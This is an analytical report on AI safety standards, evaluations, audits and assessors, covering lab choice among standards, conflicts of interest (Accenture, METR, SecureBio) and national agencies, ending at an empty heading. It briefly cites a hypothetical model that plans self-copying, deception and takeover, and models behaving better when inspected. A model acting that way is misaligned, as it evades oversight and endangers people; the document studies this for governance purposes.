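# Competing AI Safety Standards and the Race to the Bottom

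## AI safety standards and who proposes them

An AI safety standard is a set of requirements for how a company tests its AI models, guards them or manages their risks. The companies that matter most here are the labs, meaning the developers of the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Government agencies, international standards organisations, nonprofits, industry groups and the labs have all proposed requirements or guidance. Most of it is voluntary, and a lab can often choose which standard to follow and which outsiders can check its compliance.

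Some observers worry about labs' freedom to choose their own standards and outside checkers. If labs prefer the least burdensome option, the standard-setters and checkers with the weakest requirements will be adopted most, and stricter ones will have to loosen their requirements or go unused. This is usually called a race to the bottom. Other observers expect the opposite, because competition between standards has served some earlier technologies well.

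Many safety standards have an if-then form, in which a trigger creates duties for the lab. In a hypothetical standard, the trigger might be that a model can give a person with no laboratory training substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen. Before releasing such a model, the lab would have to protect its files against theft, install safeguards that block requests for such help, and pay outside experts to spend a month trying to get around the safeguards. If the experts succeeded, the lab would have to fix the weakness and restart the month of testing.

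Almost every word of this could be stricter or laxer. "Substantial help" might mean a slight improvement over a search engine or a complete working recipe. The month could be a week. The trigger could be a proxy, such as the amount of computation used in training, which is easier to check but only loosely related to danger. Someone also has to decide whether the model has met the trigger, and a lab that tests half-heartedly may never find the capability that would make the duties apply. Two standards with the same headline can therefore differ a good deal in stringency (how much a lab must do, disclose or refrain from doing), and an outsider would have to read both closely to notice.

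### Standards, evaluations, audits and certificates

In the pathogen example, the standard is the text that sets out the trigger and the duties. An evaluation is a test of the model. Researchers might ask one group of volunteers to plan a laboratory procedure with the model's help and another group to plan it with only the internet, then compare the results. The difference is called uplift, and measuring it does not settle how much is too much. An audit checks whether the lab followed the standard, including whether it ran the test properly and gave the outside experts their month. A certificate is a document in which an auditor or another body declares that the lab passed.

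"Standard" and "evaluation" are easily confused, partly because a standard can be about evaluations. In November 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, asked for public comment on a draft of this type, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes an earlier draft, which covers automated tests of language models and whose practices NIST hopes evaluators will adopt voluntarily. A lab that follows a good measurement guide could still release a model after finding alarming uplift.

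Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that confusing AI evaluations with standards has a political effect, because it gives evaluations an authority they have not earned. They use NIST's definition of a standard as an agreed way to carry out a technical process, which experts develop and a recognised body typically approves. AI evaluations often lack that agreement and approval, and the companies that sell AI design many of them, yet policymakers and companies describe evaluations in the language of standards. A lab's in-house safety policy would not be a standard under this definition either, but a study of competition has to count it as one, because a lab can point to its own policy in place of something stricter.

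On 29 September 2026, executives of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, each company is to engage an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check whether its internal controls work. The accord contains no detailed technical standard for what the auditor must test, names no auditors and sets up no government certificate. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that in December the signers agreed to have an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards for the controls they will check. This may be harmless, and an early auditor might even help write better standards, but for now each company and the auditor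 it hires decide much of what counts as passing.

### The bodies that write them

A small American centre inside NIST is one of two national agencies that come up often. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It is now called CAISSI. According to its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it helps industry develop voluntary standards, makes voluntary testing agreements with labs, and evaluates models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

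The American centre's UK counterpart is the AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the government's science and technology department. It has no direct regulatory powers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no law obliges labs to heed the American centre either. The British institute's influence comes largely through testing, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published lists of vulnerabilities it found in their models. It also contributes to international standards work, including that of the main global standards bodies' AI committee, according to the OECD.

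National agencies have their own interests in the competition between standards. The American centre's listed duties include guarding US technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and working for US "dominance" of international standards. Agencies also cooperate. In February 2026 a network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union agreed on a preliminary set of practices for automated testing (NIST, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, 2026).

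The global bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards organisations. Their joint committee has issued dozens of AI standards since 2017. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) notes that most of these deal with terminology and with how a company governs and manages its use of AI. A company could have excellent management procedures and still lack a rule for what to do when a model shows a specific dangerous ability, as in the pathogen example.

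Newer groups include companies that develop the technology. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of technology companies and civil society organisations, publishes guidance on responsible development. The Frontier Model Forum, a small industry group of leading labs, develops best practices for building advanced models safely. The companies that write its advice are also the ones that would follow it, so they bring expertise but have an obvious conflict of interest.

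Labs also write their own standards. Several have published frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models, and at a 2024 summit in Seoul many signed commitments to support outside testing (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). The if-then commitments in such frameworks are often vague and thinly justified. Karnofsky (2024) acknowledges this in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, but defends them as rough first versions, like an early software release, which companies can improve by trying them and fixing what fails. He suggests that critics focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve open questions.

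Consultancies and funders set standards less visibly. When a lab hires a consultancy as its auditor and nobody has agreed on a standard, the consultancy's checklist serves as one. The White House accord leaves room for this. A funder can attach conditions to its grants, such as using a certain test or publishing the results. Even without conditions, it can influence which tests exist. In 2024 the AI Security Institute offered researchers grants of up to £200,000 for work on AI safety, and a bounty for new evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Such funding adds to the tests a standard can draw on, but it places no duty on any lab.

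### How a lab comes to have a choice

The clearest case is voluntary adoption. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the American centre test their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that the centre had completed more than 40 assessments by then. Any of the five companies could have declined, so wide adoption is possible without compulsion. But the terms can change, and the agency said that the two older agreements had changed to match the administration's AI policy.

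A lab may also adopt a standard by choosing an assessor, an outside body that checks the lab or its models. The candidates include METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, small organisations that test models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. Each has its own methods, so the lab's choice partly determines what the assessor will look for, even though several groups have now published standards for how outside evaluation should work. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* found in October 2026 that it was still unsettled who would pay such evaluators, how much access they would have and to whom they would report. The labs have most of the leverage. The Associated Press noted that they can limit evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations.

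Binding law can also give labs a choice by offering several ways to comply. The European Union's AI Act does this for the most capable general-purpose models. Under Article 55, a lab may rely on an approved code of practice, rely on official European standards once they exist, or show the European Commission that it complies by some other adequate means. Koivula and Tlaie note that the code calls for independent assessment in certain situations. Unlike in the voluntary cases, the Commission can reject a route it finds inadequate.

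### Three ways for standards to fail

"Race to the bottom" can describe several different failures. In the first, standards get weaker. The body behind the pathogen standard sees labs choosing other standards and cuts outside testing from a month to a week. Anyone can see the change by comparing the old and new texts.

Displacement is harder to spot because no standard's text gets weaker. The strict standard stays on its author's website while labs sign up to a rival with a one-week test, so the protection in actual use weakens. The evidence is in records of which labs adopted which standard.

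Standards can also stagnate, meaning that requirements stay the same while the risks grow. A month of attempts to extract forbidden answers might be enough testing for a model that only answers questions, but miss the dangers of one that works unsupervised for days. A similar gap already exists. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the testing of AI agents, told the Associated Press that older methods look only at the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, and so can miss a serious mistake along the way. Karnofsky's defence of rough early commitments also depends on labs improving them, because a first version that nobody revises will stagnate.

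Weak standards do not prove that there is a race to the bottom, since a slow committee or an understaffed agency can let standards stagnate without any competition. Competition might even prevent such stagnation. Mueller and Yoo argue that standards bodies stay responsive because participants can leave them, as happened with the World Wide Web. In the 1990s, Tim Berners-Lee and other early developers grew tired of slow debates at the Internet Engineering Task Force and founded the World Wide Web Consortium, which proved instrumental in the web's success. Competition could therefore both keep standards current and lower them.

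All three failures differ from the more familiar race between labs, in which a company cuts its safety testing to release a model before its rivals do. That race can happen under a single standard or with none, and a lab with no commercial rival could still seek out the most lenient standard-setter. The two races are connected, though, because a lab with rivals loses more from each week of testing, which makes a lighter standard more tempting.

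### Why the answer is not obvious

A lab's freedom to choose its standard and assessor may favour the least demanding ones. Optimists point to the history of technical standards. Mueller and Yoo recall that many people once expected Bluetooth to become the usual way of connecting devices to local networks, but Wi-Fi won because it had better range and speed. They argue that decentralised choice of this kind tends to select better standards than governments do.

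The comparison with wireless standards is flawed because a customer who buys access to an AI model cannot easily tell whether its safeguards against bioweapons would hold, whereas a person with a weak wireless connection notices it at once. If the safeguards fail, most of the victims will be other people. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge part of this problem. They write that companies have a reason to adopt standards that let products work together, while other standards impose costs without an immediate benefit, and that companies may move to venues where they can write weaker rules.

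Mueller and Yoo think a race to the bottom is unlikely, since a company that rejected a stricter and more legitimate standard would risk public anger and heavier regulation. Following a widely accepted standard can also help a company defend itself in court against a claim of negligence. These pressures are real, but they are less certain to favor strict standards than Mueller and Yoo suggest. The threat of regulation works only while companies believe it, and a widely accepted standard could be a lax one that every lab has adopted.

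Much depends on whether the people whose opinion labs care about can tell a strict standard from a lax one, which is currently difficult. A 2026 NIST report only sketches how to judge whether an AI standard meets goals such as reducing harm and earning public trust. Until someone turns such a sketch into a working method, an insurer or a judge comparing two standards can rely on little beyond the texts and the reputations of those who wrote them.

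## How a less demanding standard can win a lab's adoption

Labs may also rely on reputation when they choose between standards, and this is central to one early account of how a strict standard could lose. Akash, a writer on AI governance, posted *How evals might (or might not) prevent catastrophic risks from AI* on 7 February 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. ("Evals" is short for evaluations, and the forum now lists the author as Orpheus16.) Akash was speculating, had no private information about evaluations, and expected to be wrong in several ways. But the post gives several reasons why a lab might pass over a strict standard, and most of them have nothing to do with wanting an easy one.

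### The Unified Evals Agreement

Akash began with a story in which evaluations work. Researchers develop tests during 2023, and in 2024 the leading labs sign the Unified Evals Agreement, which puts an outside board in charge of testing and auditing them. Under its if-then rules, a lab whose model shows alarming abilities or tendencies may not continue training it, enlarge it or release it without evidence that it is safe. American and European policymakers later consult the agreement's creators when writing regulations. In 2027, one of the tests reveals that a model still in training is thinking about copying itself, deceiving people and eventually overpowering humanity. The leading lab pauses, and researchers from several organisations work out how to make the model safe.

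Akash then looked for the most optimistic parts of the story and listed six ways it could fail. In one, other groups have also been writing standards. One group specialises in privacy and data monitoring, another in fairness and bias, and a third is a consulting company that has advised on safety standards in high-stakes fields such as biosecurity and nuclear energy. Some decision-makers at the labs like the Unified Evals Agreement, while others are sceptical. The decision-makers argue about the substance of the proposals and which experts to trust, then give more weight to experience in other sectors and choose the consulting company's standards.

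The labs could also adopt the agreement, but they have only just put one set of evaluations in place, and Akash imagines them replying that "we have other priorities right now." The consulting company's standards emphasize catastrophic risks much less, so the labs might never run the test that would have caught the dangerous model in 2027.

Akash put the probability that a less demanding standard wins at about 10%, assuming the earlier steps worked, and described all the post's probabilities as wild guesses. For those earlier steps, Akash gave a 25% chance that nobody develops useful evaluations and, if somebody does, a 10% chance that the major labs refuse to adopt them. The overall chance that a less demanding standard wins is therefore about 7% (0.75 × 0.9 × 0.1). These guesses show that Akash took the danger of a rival standard about as seriously as the more obvious danger that labs would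 refuse evaluations altogether, but they aren't evidence of how likely a rival standard is to win.

Others seem to have been less worried. On 25 February 2023, the AI safety researcher Ryan Kidd asked on LessWrong, *Would more model evals teams be good?* He wanted to know whether competition for big technology companies' business would give lenient evaluators a larger share of the market. Akash replied that this was plausible and quoted the scenario, but had the impression that people were quite confident it would not happen. Akash guessed that they were confident because labs care a lot about extinction risk and want good evaluations, many evaluators have good relationships with labs, and few groups other than those worried about extinction were writing evaluations or standards.

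There are now many such groups, from national agencies to consultancies, so a shortage of rivals no longer protects a strict standard. Good relationships with labs may help a strict evaluator get a hearing, but they would help a lenient one just as much. The labs' concern about extinction is the best of these reasons, but it protects only against a lab that would otherwise choose weak rules because they are weak. In Akash's scenario, the labs instead choose the advisers with the most experience.

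### Four causes

The most obvious reason for a lab to prefer a weaker standard is that it saves money and time. A month of outside testing costs more than a week and causes a longer delay, and a lab that mainly wants to reassure its customers may not care what the extra three weeks would find. In *Improving the safety of AI evals* (2023), Elliot Mckernon and Justin Shovelain of the research group Convergence Analysis warn that companies selling AI may run quick, lax evaluations to win customers' trust. They compare this to security theatre, measures that make people feel safe without protecting them. They also say that most people, including the developers of evaluations, already recognise that current tests are weak. Overconfidence may therefore become a serious problem only if the tests' reputation improves faster than the tests do.

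A lab that chooses a standard to save money will usually prefer one with weaker requirements. But clearer paperwork or automated testing could make a standard cheaper to follow without making it laxer, and choosing it for that reason would do no harm.

A lab that sincerely wants strict rules could still choose badly because it trusts a familiar adviser. The consulting company in the scenario has a record in nuclear energy, while a new group of AI researchers has little more than its arguments. A lab could reasonably prefer the company, but the company's experience may not transfer to AI. Mckernon and Shovelain point out that an AI model might behave better when it notices it is being inspected. Reactors do not pose this problem, and an adviser who has never dealt with it may not write a test for it. The consultancy may also have commercial ties to the lab, but familiarity would favour it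 even without them.

The scope of a standard can mislead a lab too. A privacy standard might set strict rules for personal data but none for pathogens, so a lab that adopted it would be no better protected against catastrophe. Kidd raised a subtler version of this problem, in which companies want evaluators to find flaws because a failure after release would hurt their share price. Evaluators would then compete to find the most bugs, but the easiest bugs to find may have little to do with rare, catastrophic failures. Competition would draw evaluators away from the worst risks, even though the companies want thorough testing and pay for it.

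Crowding out depends on which standard arrives first. A lab that has just adopted one standard has less staff time for another, and its managers may feel that they have dealt with the matter. They can then turn down a second standard regardless of how strict it is, so a strict standard that arrived first could crowd out a weaker one. But the weaker standard may often be ready first, because a short, general standard is probably quicker to write than one that needs new tests for deception or dangerous biology.

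Of these causes, only cost depends on a lab wanting weak rules. A lab that came to care deeply about safety would stop favoring lax standards, but it could still end up with one by trusting the wrong adviser, overlooking a gap in scope or putting off a second standard.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how these causes can interact. Suppose a lab adopts whichever standard has the highest credibility value minus cost, or none if every standard would leave it worse off. The credibility value is what the standard brings the lab in sales, cheaper insurance and public goodwill. Strict standard A is worth 50 and costs 40. Lenient standard B is worth 30 and costs 10.

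| Choice | Credibility value | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| B alone | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| A and B together | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| B alone, if observers discount it | 15 | 10 | 5 |

If A were the only standard available, the lab would adopt it and gain 10. Once B exists, the lab chooses it instead and gains 20. Observers still find A more credible, but the added credibility doesn't make up for A's higher cost. The public loses A's protection only because someone offered B.

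Once a lab has adopted B, adding A is not worth the cost. The table assumes that a lab with both standards is only as credible as a lab with A alone, because A covers everything that B does. Adding A would therefore gain the lab 20 but cost it 40. A's author could lower that cost by accepting work the lab had already done for B, but even if all 10 units of that work counted, adding A would cost 30, which is still more than the lab would gain.

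Observers can reverse the result. If customers and insurers realise how lax B is and value it at only 15, the lab's net gain is 10 from A and 5 from B. The lab prefers A once they value B below 20, so they have to mark B down by more than a third. A later markdown would have to be larger. If the lab has already spent its 10 on B and cannot recover the money, adding A would raise its credibility from 15 to 50, a gain of 35, but would still cost 40. The lab would stay with B until observers valued it at less than 10. It could switch more easily if B's costs recurred, as annual audit fees do.

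Observers could learn how lax an evaluator is by testing it. A reply to Kidd's question suggested sending evaluators a stream of models, some with deliberately planted flaws, without telling them which were which. An evaluator that kept passing flawed models would presumably lose credibility. The reply also pointed out that somebody might release a flawed model by accident or out of malice, that training a second, flawed version of every large model would double the expense, and that evaluators might hear through industry gossip that a real model was coming.

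The lab in this example does not prefer weak rules for their own sake. If A and B both cost 40, it would choose A. Familiarity could change that choice even at equal cost. If a well-known consultancy's name made B worth 55, B would give the lab a net benefit of 15, compared with 10 for A. A gap in scope could have the same effect if the lab's customers cared about privacy and never asked about pathogens, because B's credibility value depends on what its audience thinks to check.

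The model's credibility values are assumptions, whereas researchers working on the formal theory of forum shopping try to derive them from what observers can infer. A real lab may also value safety for its own sake, which would make A more attractive, and it will look at what other labs do. If every rival had adopted A, a lab with only B might look careless. The model also omits the harm to other people when a safeguard fails, so the lab's best choice may be much worse for everyone else.

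The model also leaves out any reaction from the standards' authors. B displaces A while both texts stay the same. The texts would start to weaken only if A's author tried to win the lab back by asking for less. Cutting A's cost to 20 might work, provided that A's credibility value stayed above 40. B's author might respond with further cuts, and the model cannot show where that would end.

### ISO/IEC 42001 as a test case

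ISO/IEC 42001, a real standard that the joint committee of ISO and IEC published in December 2023, offers a partial test of crowding out. It is a management-system standard, so it covers a company's procedures rather than its models. A company has to assign responsibility, assess risks, document its decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. It does not have to use any specific AI controls, according to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*. A lab could therefore probably meet the standard with either a month or a week of outside testing to see whether its model helps with pathogens, as long as it had assessed the risk and documented its decision.

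*ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2026), an online reference guide, explains that ISO/IEC 42001 shares its structure with ISO's other management standards, including ISO 27001 on information security. A compliance department that has worked with one will find the other familiar. Anda Bologa, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), writes that certification gives nervous corporate customers evidence that an outside auditor has examined a company's management of AI. Bologa calls it AI's first global trust mark, but notes that it does not guarantee, for example, that nobody can misuse Anthropic's model Claude. ISO/IEC 42001 has some of B's advantages in the worked example. However, it was not written as a lenient answer to catastrophic risk, and a lab could follow it alongside a much stricter standard.

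Bologa lists six companies with certificates: Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM. Meta and xAI are not on the list, though they may still have certificates. The certificates cover different things. Google's covers its cloud platform, its Workspace office software and the Gemini app, while IBM's covers the management system for its Granite language models. OpenAI claims coverage for its consumer and business products and its models, according to Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement*.

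Private certification bodies, not ISO, inspect companies and award certificates, and the rules for these bodies are recent. Schellman, a firm accredited by an American board, certified Anthropic in January 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). Later that year the joint committee published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify companies under the AI standard. Britain's accreditation service approved the first certifier under its scheme, the British Standards Institution, in January 2026.

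Anthropic kept a stricter commitment alongside its certificate, at least at first. It already had a Responsible Scaling Policy, its in-house framework for managing the risks of more capable models, and it described the certificate as building on that work. After getting the certificate, it renegotiated its testing agreement with the American government's centre and signed the White House accord, both in 2026. It might have declined both if it had become unwilling to make further commitments.

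This is only weak evidence against crowding out. In Akash's scenario the lenient standard comes first, whereas Anthropic had its own policy before it had the certificate. Dropping a policy it had written and publicised would also have been more awkward than ignoring an outsider's proposal. The government backed both later commitments, so they are a poor guide to how Anthropic would treat a nonprofit's proposal.

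Crowding out is hard to observe because a lab has little reason to announce that it has turned a standard down. Better evidence would be a record of which outside standards each lab considered before and after certification, and why it refused the ones it did. Without such a record, the spread of ISO/IEC 42001 is not enough to show whether it has displaced a stricter standard.

The accord may provide a clearer case, because its signers are due to have auditors before the minimum standards are ready. A certificate from a firm that has already audited the company's management of AI would be convenient to offer. If the signers cited their certificates as a reason not to commission anything more demanding, that would be very close to what Akash described.

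Bologa expects companies to add at least one further standard. In July 2026 two European standards organisations published the first European standard designed to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. It covers how providers of high-risk AI systems organise and document their quality controls, and it overlaps with ISO/IEC 42001. Bologa thinks companies will probably adopt both because they bring different benefits. Customers around the world recognise the ISO certificate, while the European standard will give companies a legal presumption of compliance once the European Commission formally recognises it. Large companies can handle the duplicated work, but small vendors may struggle.

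That prediction is plausible, but it does not easily apply to a voluntary standard on catastrophic risk. Such a standard offers no comparable legal benefit, so it would have to compete mainly on credibility, often among customers who already feel reassured by an ISO certificate.

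## How dependence on labs affects evaluators, consultancies, agencies and funders

When a lab picks a lenient standard or assessor, the stricter bodies it passed over lose work. Some may shrink or close while lenient ones grow. This is selection, and it can happen without anyone changing their views. A strict body may instead adapt by softening its demands to keep its work.

Suppose two assessors have ten staff each. One requires 20 days of testing per model and the other requires five, so the average, weighted by staff, is 12.5 days. If labs favour the quick assessor until it has 15 staff and the strict one has only five, the average falls to 8.75 days. The strict assessor could instead keep all ten staff by cutting its testing to 12.5 days per model, which would also bring the average to 8.75 days.

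Selection and adaptation deprive the public of the same amount of testing, but they leave different evidence. Selection affects which assessors get hired and which close, while adaptation changes the terms that one assessor accepts over several years. The remedies also differ. Funding from outside the labs can keep a strict assessor in business, but it will not stop the assessor from becoming more lenient if it still needs something else from labs, such as access to unreleased models.

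### Consultancies

A consultancy needs clients, and a lab that hires it as an assessor may also be its business partner. Accenture, a consulting company with about 799,000 staff, is both an assessor and a business partner of Anthropic. On 18 September 2026 the two companies announced that Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic, with access comparable to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Its evaluators will try to make models misbehave, assess whether the models act as their developers intend, and test their safeguards.

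Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for in-house AI safety evaluation, much as bond issuers pay the agencies that rate them. Anthropic said the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term (AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic is paying because neither source exists yet. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, which Anthropic describes as building capacity for embedded evaluation and Accenture describes more broadly as investment in AI safety.

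The commercial partnership began earlier, in December 2025, when Anthropic and Accenture formed a joint business group to help large companies adopt Claude. They planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on the model and to give tens of thousands of Accenture's developers Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this the company's largest deployment yet. The partners also launched a joint product for heads of corporate IT, built around Claude Code.

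NPR asked Anthropic and Accenture for comment while reporting *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Anthropic did not reply, and Accenture referred NPR to the two press releases, in which neither company had mentioned the potential conflict of interest.

In those releases, both companies presented Accenture's commercial experience as a qualification. Anthropic said that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI would inform the evaluations, and that outside evaluators would make Anthropic's accountability easier to verify without reducing it. Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, said that safety requires both technical expertise and an understanding of real-world use. Marc Warner, who runs Faculty, said that Faculty was built to do exactly this kind of work.

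On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the labs they examine. Accenture does not meet that condition. The researchers also said that no payment should depend on an evaluator's findings, and neither company has described any such payment.

Anthropic could pressure Accenture by ending the evaluation contract or by giving another consultancy the favoured role in selling Claude, but it may not need to. Accenture now earns money by installing Claude for its clients, so a finding that Claude was unsafe would hurt a product that Accenture sells. An evaluator who understood this might hesitate to reach a harsh conclusion even if nobody at Anthropic complained. Putting Faculty in charge partly separates the two businesses, but Warner is also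 Accenture's chief technology officer.

Accenture's size limits the pressure. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture in equal yearly payments, it would add only about 0.3% to Accenture's annual revenue, which was about $70 billion in the 2025 financial year. Anthropic also needs Accenture, which brings it corporate customers. And Accenture can work with other labs. It announced a similar commercial partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Having several partners makes it harder for any one lab to pressure Accenture, but it means that Accenture would have a conflict of interest at OpenAI too.

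A small consultancy with one large AI client would have much less protection. Such firms now have a reason to seek work from the labs, because every signer of the White House accord needs an outside auditor.

### Nonprofit evaluators

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, accepts no payment from labs. It is funded mainly by donations and refuses them from employees of the leading AI companies. It does accept free tokens, the units of text that labs charge for when people use their models, and it needs access to unreleased models. METR has disclosed that these benefits give it an incentive to keep a "cordial relationship" with AI companies.

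A lab could stop giving METR free tokens or access to unreleased models. METR's donors could pay for the tokens, but they couldn't buy access to unreleased models, where the most worrying behaviour may appear first. METR could still test models after their release without any lab's help.

METR has raised substantial sums from other sources, so a lab that disliked its findings could not leave it without money. The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED, raised about $38 million for a collaboration between METR and the research organisation RAND. About $17 million of that was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) asked for more, saying that each of the organisation's three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. The European AI Office also pays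 METR for technical help, and Britain's AI Security Institute is among its supporters.

A lab could still withhold access, and METR has made some concessions to the companies it studies. In early 2026 it ran a pilot assessment of risks at several of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety. According to a reader's comment summarising one of the report's footnotes, companies could leave the process silently at any time, and METR set a fairly high bar for contesting their redactions. METR stands by its conclusions but wants clearer standards for disclosure in future assessments.

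Customers and insurers need the missing comparisons to tell careful labs from careless ones. In the worked example with standards A and B, the lab chose the strict standard only when observers marked down the lenient one. An evaluator can be accurate about every company and still leave observers unable to mark down the lenient standard. Letting labs exit silently makes this worse, because a lab's reputation doesn't suffer if nobody sees it leave.

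SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, also had to accept less than it wanted. It had four business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before release, although at least 20 are often necessary, according to a voluntary standard for evaluators. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and disclosed the shortfall. That may well have been the right decision, because even a short test can reveal more than no test. But if every evaluator reasons this way, labs have little need to offer more time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators.

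METR has nevertheless published findings that a lab might have preferred to keep quiet. Its staff investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Ajeya Cotra of METR added that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, including some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk.

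Labs have continued to work with METR. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and access to internal systems, with no veto over their findings about risks (Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Ten days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Negotiation can therefore change at least one lab's position.

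OpenAI chose METR in November as one of four assessors, along with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. METR staff had helped investigate a security incident at OpenAI that summer and had published their findings, which did not stop OpenAI from choosing METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi considers all four good choices and points out that OpenAI made them voluntarily. But he says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

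METR's agreement with OpenAI also fell short of METR's own proposals. In October METR had published a plan for assessing whether a lab's AI agents might act against the lab's intentions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its assessment would be less extensive (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). METR may see this as a first step towards the full plan. But it accepted less without lowering what it recommends, so anyone who read only its published proposals would miss the concession.

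METR's experience is therefore some evidence of adaptation but very little evidence of selection. It is also unusual, because a lab that wants to reassure the public gains much more from METR's name than from that of a little-known evaluator. The best evidence of selection would concern strict evaluators that labs never invited, but they have no reports from inside the labs to publish.

Labs can also offer evaluators jobs, and rules about an organisation's funding don't prevent this. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, notes that few people have the mix of skills an AI auditor needs, and that the companies they would audit often tempt them away with high pay. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, describes how academics and policy experts are also moving to labs. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the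 median salary of an American professor in fields such as economics and philosophy.

An evaluator who hopes for a job at a lab may soften a report, and an organisation whose best critics keep leaving for labs will become less able to find faults. But some of those who leave may make the labs more careful from the inside.

### National agencies

National agencies such as the American centre at NIST and Britain's AI Security Institute need early access to models and help from the engineers who built them, though not the labs' money. They get this access and help largely by agreement, so a lab could decline to renew, or grant access too late for the results to affect a release. Governments decide whether the agencies survive, so the labs' influence over their survival is less direct. But an agency that no lab would work with might struggle to justify its budget, and it could avoid that by asking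 less of the labs.

Politicians made the most visible changes at the American centre, including removing "safety" from its name. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, directed it to develop guidelines on the security of AI systems. The international network of government bodies, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. According to NIST, the American centre takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence.

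Labs may have welcomed this change of purpose, but the new names are not evidence that labs caused it or that the agencies now ask less of them. The network still works on how to test models properly, which was part of its job under the old name.

The texts of the testing agreements would be better evidence, because an agency making concessions to keep its access might accept shorter notice, shallower access or tighter limits on what it could publish. The renegotiated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic are obvious ones to check. The agency attributed the changes to the administration's AI policy, which suggests pressure from the White House, but it is still unclear whether the new terms are weaker or whether the labs asked for them.

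Labs also have to consider what the rest of the government might do. Hashim writes that in June 2026 the White House told OpenAI to delay the public release of GPT-5.6. Altman told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer during a preview period. Two White House offices reportedly made the decision because of worries about cyberattacks, the same reason the release of Anthropic's Fable had been blocked earlier that month. The delay was also meant to give the government time to finish its system for testing models.

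A lab that ended its testing agreement might therefore find it harder to release its next model. This weakens labs' threat to withhold access, at least while the White House is willing to intervene, but it doesn't guarantee strict testing. Hashim points out that the government acted without a defined standard for when a model is safe to release, and without one, officials can approve a model at their discretion, just as they can block it.

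### What funders reward

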